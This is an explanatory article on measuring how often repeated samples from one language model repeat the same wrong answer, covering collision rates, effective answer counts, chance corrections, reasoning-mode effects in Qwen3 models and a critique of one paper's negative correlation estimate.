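# How often independent samples from one language model give the same wrong answer

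## What does it mean for independent samples to share an error?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It may give different answers to the same question in separate runs, with nothing carried over from one run to the next. Many users therefore ask a question ten or forty times and trust the most common answer, expecting that an error in one run is unlikely to recur in the next. The same error often does recur, even though the runs are statistically independent. This doesn't contradict their independence, and elementary probability explains most of it.

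### From tokens to an answer distribution

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. Raising a setting called temperature spreads the probabilities more evenly across tokens, and lowering it concentrates them on the most likely ones. A *sample* (or draw) is one complete answer from one run, generated without access to the other runs. Samples can differ in substance as well as in wording. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), researchers ask a model to predict how individual people vote, and for the same voter profile it can predict a Democratic vote in one run and a Republican vote in another.

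On harder questions, the model usually writes a reasoning chain, a series of intermediate steps, before its final answer. Two samples almost never contain the same chain. Even if every token in a 200-token chain had probability 0.9, the model would produce that exact chain less than once in a billion runs.

Final answers repeat far more easily, because many different chains end in the same place. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, illustrate this with a word problem about selling eggs: two differently worded chains both end in $18, and another makes a mistake and ends elsewhere. To get the probability of a final answer $a$, one adds up the probabilities of all the chains $r$ that lead to it:

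$$P(a \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{r} P(r, a \mid \text{prompt})$$

Doing this for every possible final answer gives the *answer distribution* for that prompt, model and settings. The answer with the largest share is the *most probable answer*, and it can be right or wrong. The distribution is not observed directly but estimated by repeated sampling.

### Two draws from one uneven distribution

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question with probability 0.3. It gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.5, and each of four other wrong answers with probability 0.05.

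Two samples are independent if the outcome of one doesn't change the probabilities for the other. If the first sample gives the leading wrong answer, the second still has a 0.5 chance of giving it. The probability that both give it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so a quarter of all pairs share this error even though neither run influences the other.

Each of the four minor wrong answers adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the probability of a match, which brings the total probability of identical wrong answers to 0.26. Both samples are wrong, identically or not, with probability 0.7² = 0.49. Given that both are wrong, they match with probability 0.26/0.49, or about 0.53. This probability is the *wrong-answer collision rate*. A *collision* occurs when two samples give the same final answer, ignoring trivial differences in format.

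On a second question, the right answer might again have probability 0.3, but with the five wrong answers at 0.14 each. The collision rate among wrong answers is then 0.098/0.49 = 0.20, the lowest possible with five wrong answers. Accuracy is the same on both questions, so the whole difference between 0.20 and 0.53 comes from how unevenly the model spreads its errors.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, write the probability that two samples give the same answer, right or wrong, as $\sum_a P(a)^2$, the sum of the squared answer probabilities. For the original question, this is 0.09 for matches on the right answer plus 0.26 for matches on a wrong one, or 0.35. About three quarters of matching pairs (0.26 out of 0.35) are therefore wrong, so two samples that agree are more likely to be wrong than a single sample is. Khanbayov and Kurban picture the answer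 distribution as a bar chart in which agreement depends on the height of the tallest bar, and correctness depends on which answer that bar represents.

A wrong answer that many samples give, like the one with probability 0.5 here, is a *shared-attractor error*. The term describes only the pattern of answers, not what happens inside the model. In the strictest case, a *self-consistent error*, every sample gives the same wrong answer. How often that happens depends heavily on the number of samples. Ten samples on the example question would all give the leading wrong answer about once in a thousand attempts (0.5¹⁰). If that answer had probability 0.95, they would all give it about 60% of the time.

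For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), several people separately ran the same models on GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. On two questions whose listed answer is B, everyone who ran them got C, across several model conditions. Ding adds that a minority of GPQA items look ambiguous or mislabelled, so some apparent shared errors may be faults in the answer key. On AIME, a mathematics competition with integer answers, confident errors often had no single stable wrong number.

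### Independent draws are not independent evidence

If a thermometer runs two degrees high, ten readings will all include that error. Averaging them reduces the independent random variation between readings but leaves the two degrees. Samples from one model can share an error in a similar way. Each run selects tokens with fresh randomness, but every run draws its answer from the same distribution.

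Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, puts this formally. Each question has its own success probability $q$. Given $q$, the outcomes of separate calls are independent. Across questions they are dependent, because calls on the same question share the same $q$. Imagine a test on which half the questions have $q = 0.9$ and half have $q = 0.1$. A single sample is right half the time. But if the first sample on some question is wrong, the second is wrong with probability 0.82, because the first failure makes it likely that the question is one of the hard ones. An observer who treated the two failures as separate pieces of evidence would expect 0.5. In Liu's notation, with mean success $\mu$ and a probability $\nu$ that two calls are both right, the correlation of correctness is

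$$\rho = \frac{\nu - \mu^2}{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

which here comes to 0.64.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured both shared and independent error in one dataset. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that one can only estimate roughly, from 15 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) at temperature 0.4. They expressed each error in orders of magnitude and split it into the model's average error on that question, which all its draws share, and a remainder particular to the draw. The correlation between the remainders of two draws ranged from −0.010 to +0.032 across models, near zero as independent sampling predicts. The full errors of two draws from the same model had a correlation of 0.906 across all questions.

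A standard formula from survey statistics, $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, converts such a correlation into an effective number of independent draws. At 0.906, thirty draws count for about 1.1. Combining thirty answers accordingly reduced error by a median of 1.7% relative to one answer, whereas draws with no shared error on each question would have reduced it by 74–79%. This is probably the clearest demonstration that independently drawn answers may not provide independent evidence. However, the models are mostly small, and the answers are numerical estimates, so 0.906 is a correlation between the sizes of errors, not a collision rate. Mistakes in the answer key would also show up as shared error, but the paper's audit flagged only 5.5% of items as possible mistakes.

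The pattern also holds where answers are exactly right or wrong. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) reanalysed a log of 500 competition mathematics problems. The log had 256 samples per problem in each of five sessions from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, at temperature 0.8. After accounting for each problem's own success rate, the dependence between attempts at the same problem was about 0.0007, effectively zero. The answers were still concentrated. The effective number of answers, $1/\sum_a P(a)^2$, had a median of about thirteen, counting right and wrong answers together. (For the worked example it is 1/0.35, or 2.9.) The same dependence over items appears when samples serve as votes on the quality of other models' outputs. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), juries that repeated one Qwen3 model had error correlations of 0.944 to 0.972.

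All of this assumes that samples are independent given the prompt, and a careless set-up can break that assumption. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (Nowak, 2025) lists shared randomness and caching (a server returning a stored response) among the ways this can happen, and Liu adds correlated decoding streams. The condition "given the prompt" also matters. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's main dataset, some runs used a revised prompt, and ignoring this made the remainders of draws from one model, Qwen3-8B, appear to correlate at up to 0.65. The draws had no effect on each other, but they appeared correlated because some came from one answer distribution and some from another.

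### The expectation that wrong answers scatter

The practice of asking a model the same question repeatedly and counting its answers goes back largely to Wang and colleagues, who named it self-consistency. Their method samples a set of reasoning chains and returns the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning that led to it. It is also called majority voting, though *plurality vote* is more exact because the winning answer need not appear in more than half of the samples. *Agreement* is the share of samples that give the winning answer.

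They expected voting to work because they hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to reach the same final answer, whereas chains containing a mistake are "less likely to arrive at the *same* answer". They therefore expected most questions to resemble the flatter version of the worked example, where the right answer has probability 0.3, five wrong answers have 0.14 each, and a vote returns the right one. In the original version, a large enough vote returns the wrong answer.

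The results supported the hypothesis. With 40 independent samples per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose to 74.4%, from 56.5% with a single chain built by always taking the most probable token. Accuracy rose on nearly every task for all four models tested. Bay and Yearick's log shows the scattering more directly. The right answer was the most common answer on 45% of problems, but it had more than half of the samples on only 20%. On the other 25%, it was the most common with half the samples or fewer because the errors were too scattered for any one wrong answer to outnumber it.

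But these figures are weak evidence about the questions where the most probable answer is wrong. Voting can raise average accuracy a good deal even when samples mostly give the same wrong answer on those questions, because it helps on every question where errors scatter and hurts only where a wrong answer is the most common. Errors seem to scatter on many questions, but it seems risky to assume that they scatter on any particular one. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, therefore measures the spread of wrong answers separately from accuracy.

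The name "self-consistency" can mislead, because a model's samples can agree and still be wrong. Wang and colleagues likened their method to a "self-ensemble", by analogy with ensembles of separately trained models, but its samples all come from a single answer distribution. Nowak defines self-consistency error as the probability that a new sample disagrees with the model's own most probable answer, so a model that gave the same wrong answer every time would have a self-consistency error of zero.

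### Failing together and failing alike

Researchers use "correlated errors" to mean several different things, and a figure for one can't be used for another. The wrong-answer collision rate applies to one model and one question, and it depends on *which* wrong answers the samples give.

Failing on the same questions is a looser relation than giving the same wrong answers. Two runs over a hundred-question test could miss the same thirty questions and give different wrong answers to every one. On a yes/no question, two wrong answers must match. A correlation of correctness, like Liu's $\rho$, measures how much the failures overlap but not whether the wrong answers match. Bay and Yearick found this correlation to be between 0.41 and 0.61 over problems for two Llama-3 models on two mathematics sets. They calculate that ten thousand samples of one problem give about as much information about a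 model's accuracy on a whole benchmark as two independent samples.

This overlap appears to come from the questions rather than from some runs being better than others. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) tested whether groups of questions tend to be right or wrong together in the same pass over a benchmark, beyond what each question's own success rate explains. The test found no such grouping in twelve sets of passes where every answer had its own random seed, the number that fixes the sampler's random choices. It found grouping in all three sets where the questions in a pass shared a seed or the same example questions in the prompt. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the test would often miss a small cluster of linked questions.

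Different models often make the same mistake too, but this is a separate matter because their answer distributions can differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions from the Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, against one third for random choice. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. These results show that many models give some of the same wrong answers, but they don't measure how often one model repeats an error. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured both on their estimation task and found that errors correlated at 0.591 between draws from different models and 0.906 between draws from the same one.

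Some measures combine these relations by design. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) counts the pairs of answers in which two models are wrong in the same way and divides by all pairs in which at least one is wrong. The score therefore rises when the models fail together more often, as well as when their wrong answers match more often. If two models both had the answer distribution of the worked example, this measure would give 0.26/0.91, or about 0.29, while the wrong-answer collision rate would be 0.53.

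## How is the rate of identical wrong answers measured?

The collision rate of 0.53 in the worked example came from known answer probabilities. With a real model, researchers must estimate the rate from a limited number of samples per question. Their estimate depends on how they count pairs, what they accept as the same answer, and which questions they include. Two studies can therefore report quite different rates for models that behave the same way.

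### Counting matching pairs of wrong answers

The most direct estimate is the *collision index* of Althoubi. For one question, let $n$ be the number of wrong samples and $n_a$ the number that give a particular wrong answer $a$. The index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to pick one wrong sample and then another wrong sample. The numerator is the number of those picks in which both samples give the same answer.

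Suppose a model answers a mathematics question eight times. Two samples are right, four give the wrong answer 12, one gives 15 and one gives 20. Six samples are wrong, so the denominator is 6 × 5 = 30. The answer 12 contributes 4 × 3 = 12 to the numerator, while 15 and 20 contribute nothing because each occurs only once. The index is 12/30, or 0.40.

If order doesn't matter, 6 of the 15 pairs of wrong answers match, a rate of 0.40. The eight samples form 28 pairs, so those 6 are 21% of all pairs. This 21% is how often a user who draws two samples would get the same wrong answer twice. It falls whenever the model becomes more accurate, even if its remaining errors are as concentrated as before, whereas 0.40 describes the errors alone.

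Subtracting one from each count matters when there are few samples. A simpler estimate sums the squared shares of the wrong answers, which gives (4/6)² + (1/6)² + (1/6)² = 0.50. This is too high because it also pairs every sample with itself. If a question has only two wrong samples and they disagree, the simpler estimate is 0.50, while the collision index is 0. The collision index equals the true rate on average when there are at least two wrong samples.

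The rate for a single question is still very noisy (with two wrong samples it can only be 0 or 1), so Althoubi averages it over all questions with at least two wrong samples, weighting each question equally. The data are eight samples per question on 1,171 questions, drawn at temperature 0.6 from six open-weight models. Two of the models ran both with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out a chain of reasoning before its answer.

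Because a question counts only if at least two samples are wrong, the average depends on the number of samples. If a model gets a question wrong 10% of the time, the chance of two or more errors is only about 19% with eight samples but about 99% with 64. An average based on eight samples therefore includes disproportionately many questions that the model usually gets wrong. Using 64 samples from the same model would change the mix of questions and could give a different rate.

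Nowak analyses a related small-sample problem for questions with two possible answers. He estimates how often a model departs from its more common answer by taking the smaller of the two observed shares. If the model is split evenly, that share should be 0.50, but with eight calls it averages about 0.36, because eight calls rarely split exactly four to four. Using few repeats therefore makes a model look more consistent than it is. Nowak recommends dividing a fixed budget of calls roughly evenly between questions and repeats to limit this error. For 10,000 calls, his formula gives about 63 questions with 160 repeats each. This recommendation follows largely from the bias in his estimate. The collision index has no such bias for a given question, so a study of collisions would probably do better with more questions and fewer repeats, as long as most questions still yield several wrong samples.

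### Requiring every sample to match

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a much stricter criterion. The model first answers at temperature zero, where it always takes the most probable next token. If that answer is wrong, the model answers 15 more times at temperature 0.5. The error is *self-consistent* if all 15 samples mean the same as the first answer, and *inconsistent* otherwise. The paper tests Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of 1 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions.

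If a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.99, all 15 samples will give it 86% of the time. At probability 0.9, this happens only 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵), so the test will usually label the error inconsistent. The inconsistent group therefore probably contains many errors that would easily win a plurality vote.

With five samples instead of 15, an answer with probability 0.9 would pass 59% of the time, so counts of self-consistent errors are not comparable between studies that use different numbers of samples.

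The unanimity test and the collision index can give opposite results. If a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.3 and gives a single wrong answer with probability 0.7, any two wrong samples must match, so the collision rate is 1. Yet 15 samples will all be wrong only about once in 210 attempts. For a question to pass the unanimity test, the model must almost never answer it correctly and must almost always give the same wrong answer. The share of questions that pass can therefore change with accuracy alone, even if the spread of errors stays the same. Althoubi considered the rate of unanimously wrong questions as a second measure of concentration but withdrew it for a similar reason.

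### The effective number of answers

The *effective number of answers*, $1/\sum_a P(a)^2$, is another way to express concentration. If a model spreads its samples evenly over five answers, each has probability 0.2, the squares add up to 0.2, and the effective number is 5. If the shares are uneven, the effective number is smaller than the number of different answers. Bay and Yearick found a median effective number of about thirteen in 256 samples, which means that the answers were as concentrated as if the model had chosen evenly among thirteen, though it may have produced more than thirteen different answers.

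Bay and Yearick use this number as a rough guide to how many samples a vote needs before its winner stops changing. Like agreement, it can't show whether the winner is right. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) notes that the most common answer can have a share of 1 even when every sample is wrong. Applying the formula to only the wrong answers gives the reciprocal of the collision rate, which is 1/0.40, or 2.5, in the eight-sample example.

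Some researchers use entropy instead, $-\sum_a P(a)\log P(a)$, which is zero when all samples agree and rises as they spread out. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides it by the logarithm of the number of samples, so the result lies between 0 and 1 for any number of samples. Althoubi writes that Li and colleagues (2026) independently proposed computing entropy over wrong answers alone, and that entropy and the collision index rank distributions in the same order.

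Collision rate and entropy usually agree on which model's errors are more concentrated, but not always. Suppose one model gives a particular wrong answer in 60% of its errors and forty other wrong answers in 1% each, while a second model divides its errors evenly among three answers. The first model's errors are more concentrated by collision rate (0.36 against 0.33) but more scattered by entropy (2.15 against 1.10, using natural logarithms), because entropy gives more weight to rare answers. The collision rate seems the better measure here, since the most common wrong answer decides a vote.

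### Deciding what counts as the same answer

All of these measures require a rule for when two answers are the same. For mathematics questions with numerical answers, Althoubi removes differences of format and then compares the numbers. For multiple-choice questions, Althoubi compares the option letters. Both comparisons are easy to reproduce, but neither works when the answer is a phrase or a sentence, because two samples can express the same answer in different words.

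For such questions, Tan and colleagues use a language model trained to judge entailment, meaning whether one statement follows from another. They treat two answers as equivalent only if each entails the other, since "it is a whale" entails "it is a mammal" but not the reverse. The judging model returns a probability, so the test also needs a threshold. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* sets it at 0.5 in each direction, and a higher threshold would count fewer answers as equivalent.

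Mistakes in this step can change the collision index substantially. In the eight-sample example, if the judge failed to group one of the four samples giving 12 with the other three, the index would fall from 0.40 to 0.20. If it wrongly merged 15 and 20, the index would rise to 0.47. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses a language model to group answers, describes both kinds of mistake. It cites audits on short factual questions in which such grouping was about 94% accurate. Most of the mistakes were failures to group long-winded refusals together.

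The unanimity test is especially sensitive to answers wrongly judged to be different. Sixteen answers form 120 pairs, and one such mistake can make a self-consistent error count as inconsistent. This is another reason to treat the count of self-consistent errors as a low estimate, though a judge that merges answers too readily would raise it. Tan and colleagues used a separate model, Llama-3.1-70B, to decide whether answers were right. People who checked 300 answers disagreed with it on only one, but they checked correctness, not whether two answers meant the same thing.

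### Handling samples without a readable answer

Some samples contain no usable answer. The model may refuse, reach its output limit, or answer a multiple-choice question with something that isn't on the list. Suppose we add two such samples to the eight-sample example. Leaving them out keeps the index at 0.40. Counting them as two different wrong answers lowers it to 12/56, or 0.21. Counting them as the same wrong answer, "unreadable", lowers it to 14/56, or 0.25.

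Althoubi leaves unreadable samples out of the multiple-choice figures. Before this step, one model appeared to give 20 different answers on a benchmark with four options. Gemma-3-12B was a particular problem, because in 7% of its GPQA samples it gave a value it had calculated instead of an option letter. Models differ in how often they do this, so counting unreadable samples as wrong answers would have lowered the index more for some models than for others. Tan and colleagues similarly remove refusals before classifying errors.

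Leaving samples out is only safe if the models or settings being compared lose similar numbers of them. On the AIME mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B reached its output limit in 9.2% of samples with reasoning mode on and 6.8% with it off. These samples may well come from the questions on which answers would have varied most, so removing them could make the remaining answers look more concentrated. Althoubi checked this and found that the share of readable answers never differed by more than two percentage points between the two modes. A gap that small seems unlikely to produce the differences in collision rate that the paper reports.

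### What would chance produce?

If a model picked at random among the wrong options, two wrong samples would match one third of the time on a four-option question, which has three wrong options, and one ninth of the time on a ten-option question. On an open-ended question with a numerical answer, random wrong answers would almost never match. A collision rate of 0.3 would therefore be close to chance on a four-option question but high on an open-ended one.

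A common correction subtracts the chance rate $e$ and divides by the largest possible excess:

$$\kappa = \frac{C - e}{1 - e}$$

Corrected for chance, a rate of 0.60 becomes 0.40 with four options and 0.55 with ten. The chance rate also varies between datasets. When Kim and colleagues compared different models, the chance rate was only 12.7% on their second dataset, from the HuggingFace leaderboard. Every pair of models agreed more often than chance on that dataset, as did 97.5% of pairs on the Helm questions.

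However, uniform guessing is a weak standard. Exam writers include plausible wrong options, so even unrelated models are likely to favour some wrong options over others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* therefore compares each pair of models with a separate baseline for each question, which is how often wrong answers from the other 36 models in the study match each other on that question. A pair scores above zero only if it matches more often than the appeal of that question's wrong options and the two models' error rates would predict.

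This correction makes sense for studying similarities between models, but not for predicting whether repeated samples from one model will agree on an error. If every model tends to choose the same wrong option, subtracting that option's general appeal could reduce the score to about zero, even though a vote among the samples would still return the wrong answer. The uncorrected rate, reported with the number of options, is the relevant measure for that prediction.

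### Models that err on different questions

The collision index only covers questions that a model gets wrong at least twice, and a more accurate model has fewer of these. Suppose two models have a collision rate of 0.8 on the same 20 difficult questions. The first model makes no other errors. The second also fails on 80 easier questions, where its wrong answers vary more and its collision rate is 0.3. The first model's average is 0.8 and the second's is 0.4, even though they have the same collision rate on the questions both get wrong.

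Althoubi faced this problem when comparing reasoning mode on and off in the same model. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen3-8B had at least two wrong samples on 25 problems with reasoning on and on 117 with it off. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only the 21 problems that had at least two wrong samples in both modes. This removes most of the distortion but makes the estimate less precise. The 95% interval for the difference between the modes ran from −0.08 to +0.24. Althoubi dropped one of the ten planned comparisons because it had only seven problems in common, below the paper's minimum of ten.

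### Difficulty, dependence and concentration

Many studies report a correlation of correctness instead of a collision rate. This correlation can be high for two unrelated reasons other than the concentration of wrong answers.

One reason is that questions differ in difficulty, as in the earlier imaginary test with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1. Bay and Yearick measure this difference as the variance of the success rates across questions, divided by $\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the average success rate. This ratio is 0.402 in their log of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

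The other possible reason is that the runs really do depend on each other, for example because something about a session makes all of its samples better or worse. To test this, Bay and Yearick compared each problem's success rate across the five sessions and subtracted the variation that 256 random draws would produce anyway. What remained was 0.0007, with a 95% interval of 0.0005 to 0.0009. They combine the two quantities as

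$$\rho = \rho_b + (1-\rho_b)\rho_w$$

where $\rho_b$ is the spread of difficulty and $\rho_w$ the dependence between runs. This predicts a total correlation of 0.402, and calculating it directly from pairs of samples in the same session gives 0.401. Practically all the correlation in this log therefore comes from difficulty.

| Quantity | What it compares | Value in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of difficulty | Success rates of different questions | 0.402 |
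| Dependence between runs | Success rates of one question in different sessions | 0.0007 |
| Concentration of answers | Shares of different answers to one question | Median effective number of about 13 |

The concentration of answers cannbe calculated from right-or-wrong scores alone. The two versions of the worked example, for instance, would contribute identically to both correlations. A finding of "uncorrelated errors" across repeated samples can therefore be correct about dependence between runs even if every wrong sample gives the same answer.

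### A negative correlation that comes from the formula

*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) reports that errors in repeated samples are negatively correlated, which would mean that one sample's failure makes the next more likely to succeed. Nitarach had entered a competition in which programs solve 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. His program drew several answers to each problem at temperature 1.0 and took a weighted vote. He estimated the correlation in 19 cases, covering four models, and all 19 estimates were negative. He concluded that wrong answers scatter across many values and that more varied prompts had no correlation left to remove.

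The estimates can't support that conclusion, because the formula gives a negative number whatever the model does. For $v$ right answers out of $N$, Nitarach uses

$$\hat\rho = \frac{\dfrac{v(v-1)}{N(N-1)} - \hat p^2}{\hat p(1-\hat p)}, \qquad \hat p = \frac{v}{N}$$

The first term is the observed share of pairs in which both answers are right. The formula then subtracts $\hat p^2$, the share one would expect from independent samples with success rate $\hat p$. The trouble is that $\hat p$ comes from the same $N$ samples. Substituting $v/N$ for $\hat p$ in the numerator gives

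$$\frac{v(v-1)}{N(N-1)} - \frac{v^2}{N^2} = \frac{v\,[N(v-1) - v(N-1)]}{N^2(N-1)} = -\frac{v(N-v)}{N^2(N-1)}$$

and the denominator becomes

$$\hat p(1-\hat p) = \frac{v(N-v)}{N^2}$$

Dividing one by the other cancels every term that contains $v$:

$$\hat\rho = -\frac{1}{N-1}$$

This derivation is an original calculation, not one that Nitarach or Bay and Yearick give, but it is easy to check with numbers. With eight samples, one right answer gives (0 − 1/64)/(7/64) = −1/7. Four right answers give (12/56 − 1/4)/(1/4), which is also −1/7. The result depends only on how many samples there were, and it matches all 19 published values:

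| Samples $N$ | $-1/(N-1)$ | Value Nitarach reports | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.500 | −0.500 | 11 |
| 5 | −0.250 | −0.250 | 1 |
| 7 (inferred) | −0.167 | −0.167 | 2 |
| 8 | −0.143 | −0.143 | 2 |
| 11 (inferred) | −0.100 | −0.100 | 1 |
| 16 | −0.067 | −0.067 | 2 |

Nitarach doesn't state that any case had 7 or 11 samples, so those two numbers are inferences from the reported values. They are plausible because his program cancelled the remaining attempts on a problem once four had agreed, which would leave some problems with fewer answers than planned. He notes that −0.500 is the mathematical minimum for three samples and treats those eleven cases as evidence only for the sign. But −0.500 is the only value the formula can give for three samples, and the values in the other eight cases are fixed in the same way, so the sign isn't informative either.

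The formula is also undefined when all the answers are right or all are wrong, because its denominator is then zero. Nitarach therefore leaves those problems out. But a self-consistent error could occur only on problems where every answer is wrong.

A sound estimate would need a success rate from another source, such as a separate set of runs on the same problem. Even then, it would measure dependence between runs, and a value near zero wouldn't show that wrong answers differ from one another. Nitarach's own account of his results suggests that wrong answers do coincide. He attributes the gap between his best score and the number of problems the model can solve within 20 attempts to right answers that lose the vote to "a more common wrong one". That could hardly happen often unless several samples gave the same wrong answer.

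Bay and Yearick cite Nitarach's paper for the claim that sampling at a high temperature already largely removes the correlation between one model's errors. They should have doubted this claim because of their own theory, which shows that the correlation can't be negative if the order of the samples carries no information and one could in principle keep drawing them indefinitely. They also advise setting negative estimates to zero. Their own figure of 0.0007 comes from a different log and a different calculation, so the error doesn't affect it. But they measured it only at temperature 0.8, so neither set of estimates supports the claim about high temperature.

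## How often do two wrong answers match?

Two wrong answers from one model may match only one time in ten, or more than three times in four. Althoubi measured both extremes in Qwen3-32B, the lower on competition mathematics with the model's reasoning mode off and the higher on multiple-choice questions with it on.

The measurements cover five question sets. Three contain mathematics problems with open-ended answers: MATH-500, 90 problems from AIME, and 83 from AMC, an easier American school competition. The other two are multiple choice, with 198 four-option questions from GPQA-Diamond and 300 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro. The data contain 74,944 samples, with eight samples per question at temperature 0.6. The table gives the average collision index for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, the two models that ran in both modes. The last column gives the number of different answers each mode produced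 across the whole question set.

| Question set | Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Difference | Different answers, off / on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | 0.379 | 0.509 | +0.130 | 522 / 339 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-32B | 0.297 | 0.487 | +0.190 | 542 / 334 |
| AIME | Qwen3-8B | 0.141 | 0.263 | +0.122 | 292 / 143 |
| AIME | Qwen3-32B | 0.096 | 0.193 | +0.097 | 324 / 152 |
| AMC | Qwen3-8B | 0.218 | 0.253 | +0.035 | 106 / 67 |
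| AMC | Qwen3-32B | 0.163 | 0.594 | +0.431 | 122 / 52 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Qwen3-8B | 0.650 | 0.771 | +0.121 | 4 / 4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Qwen3-32B | 0.609 | 0.744 | +0.135 | 4 / 4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-8B | 0.601 | 0.748 | +0.147 | 10 / 10 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-32B | 0.590 | 0.771 | +0.181 | 10 / 10 |

### Where errors cluster and where they scatter

How often two wrong answers match depends most on the format of the question. With reasoning off, the match rate ranges from 0.096 to 0.379 on mathematics and from 0.590 to 0.650 on multiple choice. With reasoning on, it ranges from 0.193 to 0.594 on mathematics and from 0.744 to 0.771 on multiple choice.

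Some of these matches happen by chance because the model chooses from a fixed list of options. With reasoning off, the rates corrected for chance are 0.41 to 0.48 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.54 to 0.55 on MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro's questions have more options, so fewer matches are expected by chance. Its wrong answers are therefore more concentrated than GPQA-Diamond's after the correction, though they look slightly less concentrated in the table. Both corrected ranges are still well above the mathematics rates.

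Wrong answers match least often on AIME, but still far more often than chance would predict. An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so random wrong answers would match in about one pair in a thousand. Wrong answers from Qwen3-32B matched at a rate of 0.096, about a hundred times as often. Wrong answers spread evenly over about ten values would match at the same rate.

Within mathematics, wrong answers matched less often on the harder sets. With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B was right in 19% of its samples on AIME, 64% on AMC and 84% on MATH-500, and its collision rates were 0.141, 0.218 and 0.379 respectively. The larger model showed the same pattern. It seems that a model can go wrong in many ways on a problem far beyond its ability, while its remaining errors on an easier set are more often specific mistakes that it repeats.

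Faulty answer keys could explain part of this pattern, though. If the listed answer to a problem is wrong and the model gives the correct one eight times, the index counts eight matching errors. Such problems make up a larger share of a model's apparent failures as its accuracy rises. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B had only 25 MATH-500 problems with two or more wrong samples. Suppose, for illustration, that five of these had faulty keys and that all the samples agreed on each. An average rate of 0.39 on the other 20 would then be enough to produce the reported 0.509.

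### Switching reasoning on

Comparisons between reasoning models and other models usually can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in size, training data and training method. Qwen3 allows a cleaner test because a flag in the prompt template switches its reasoning mode on or off without changing the model's parameters. This is harder with closed models. Althoubi reports that Bahuguna (2026) tried the flag on a hosted model, and that the provider accepted it but ignored it.

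Qwen3-8B wrote about 5,250 tokens per answer on MATH-500 with reasoning on, and still wrote about 1,200 with it off, so the comparison is probably between a long worked solution and a short one.

The collision rate rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because two models from one family answered the same questions. If they were independent and reasoning had no effect, all ten would rise by chance only once in 1,024 attempts. If each model counted as a single observation, both would rise by chance a quarter of the time. The right figure lies between these, and Althoubi puts more weight on the fact that both models showed a rise on all five question sets than on the probability.

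The two modes fail on different problems, but that explains little of the rise in the rate. On problems that both modes got wrong at least twice, the rate still rose in all nine comparisons with enough such problems, by 0.084 to 0.156 (median 0.124). This check doesn't rule out faulty answer keys as a cause, because a more accurate mode would more consistently give the true answer to a mislabelled problem, which would be marked wrong.

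The individual comparisons are much less certain than the overall pattern. On the full sets of problems, six of the ten 95% intervals exclude zero. On the shared problems, only three of nine do, all for multiple-choice questions. (The paper's caption gives four, but only three of the reported intervals exclude zero.) Each mathematics comparison has only 12 to 28 shared problems, while each multiple-choice comparison has 47 to 94. The evidence that reasoning concentrates errors is therefore fairly strong for these two models on multiple choice and only suggestive on mathematics. All the samples also come from one random seed, in a preprint by a single author, so an independent repeat on more mathematics problems would be very useful.

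Althoubi also cites the counts of different answers as a sign of concentration. On mathematics, the models gave 43% to 65% as many different answers with reasoning on as with it off. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a more accurate model has fewer chances to give different wrong answers. On AIME, reasoning cut Qwen3-8B's readable wrong samples from about 537 to 144, while its different answers fell less, from 292 to 143. The counts must also include right answers, because if all 143 different answers were wrong, the 144 wrong samples could contain only one match. The collision index avoids both problems.

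A higher collision rate can come with fewer repeated errors in total. If two wrong samples were picked at random on each MATH-500 problem where Qwen3-8B had at least two, they would match on about 13 problems with reasoning on (25 × 0.509) and about 44 with it off (117 × 0.379). The same calculation gives fewer matches with reasoning on in all nine comparisons for which Althoubi gives the number of problems. The gap for Qwen3-8B is much narrower on GPQA-Diamond, with matches on about 77 questions with reasoning on and 88 with it off, because reasoning removed a smaller share of the errors there.

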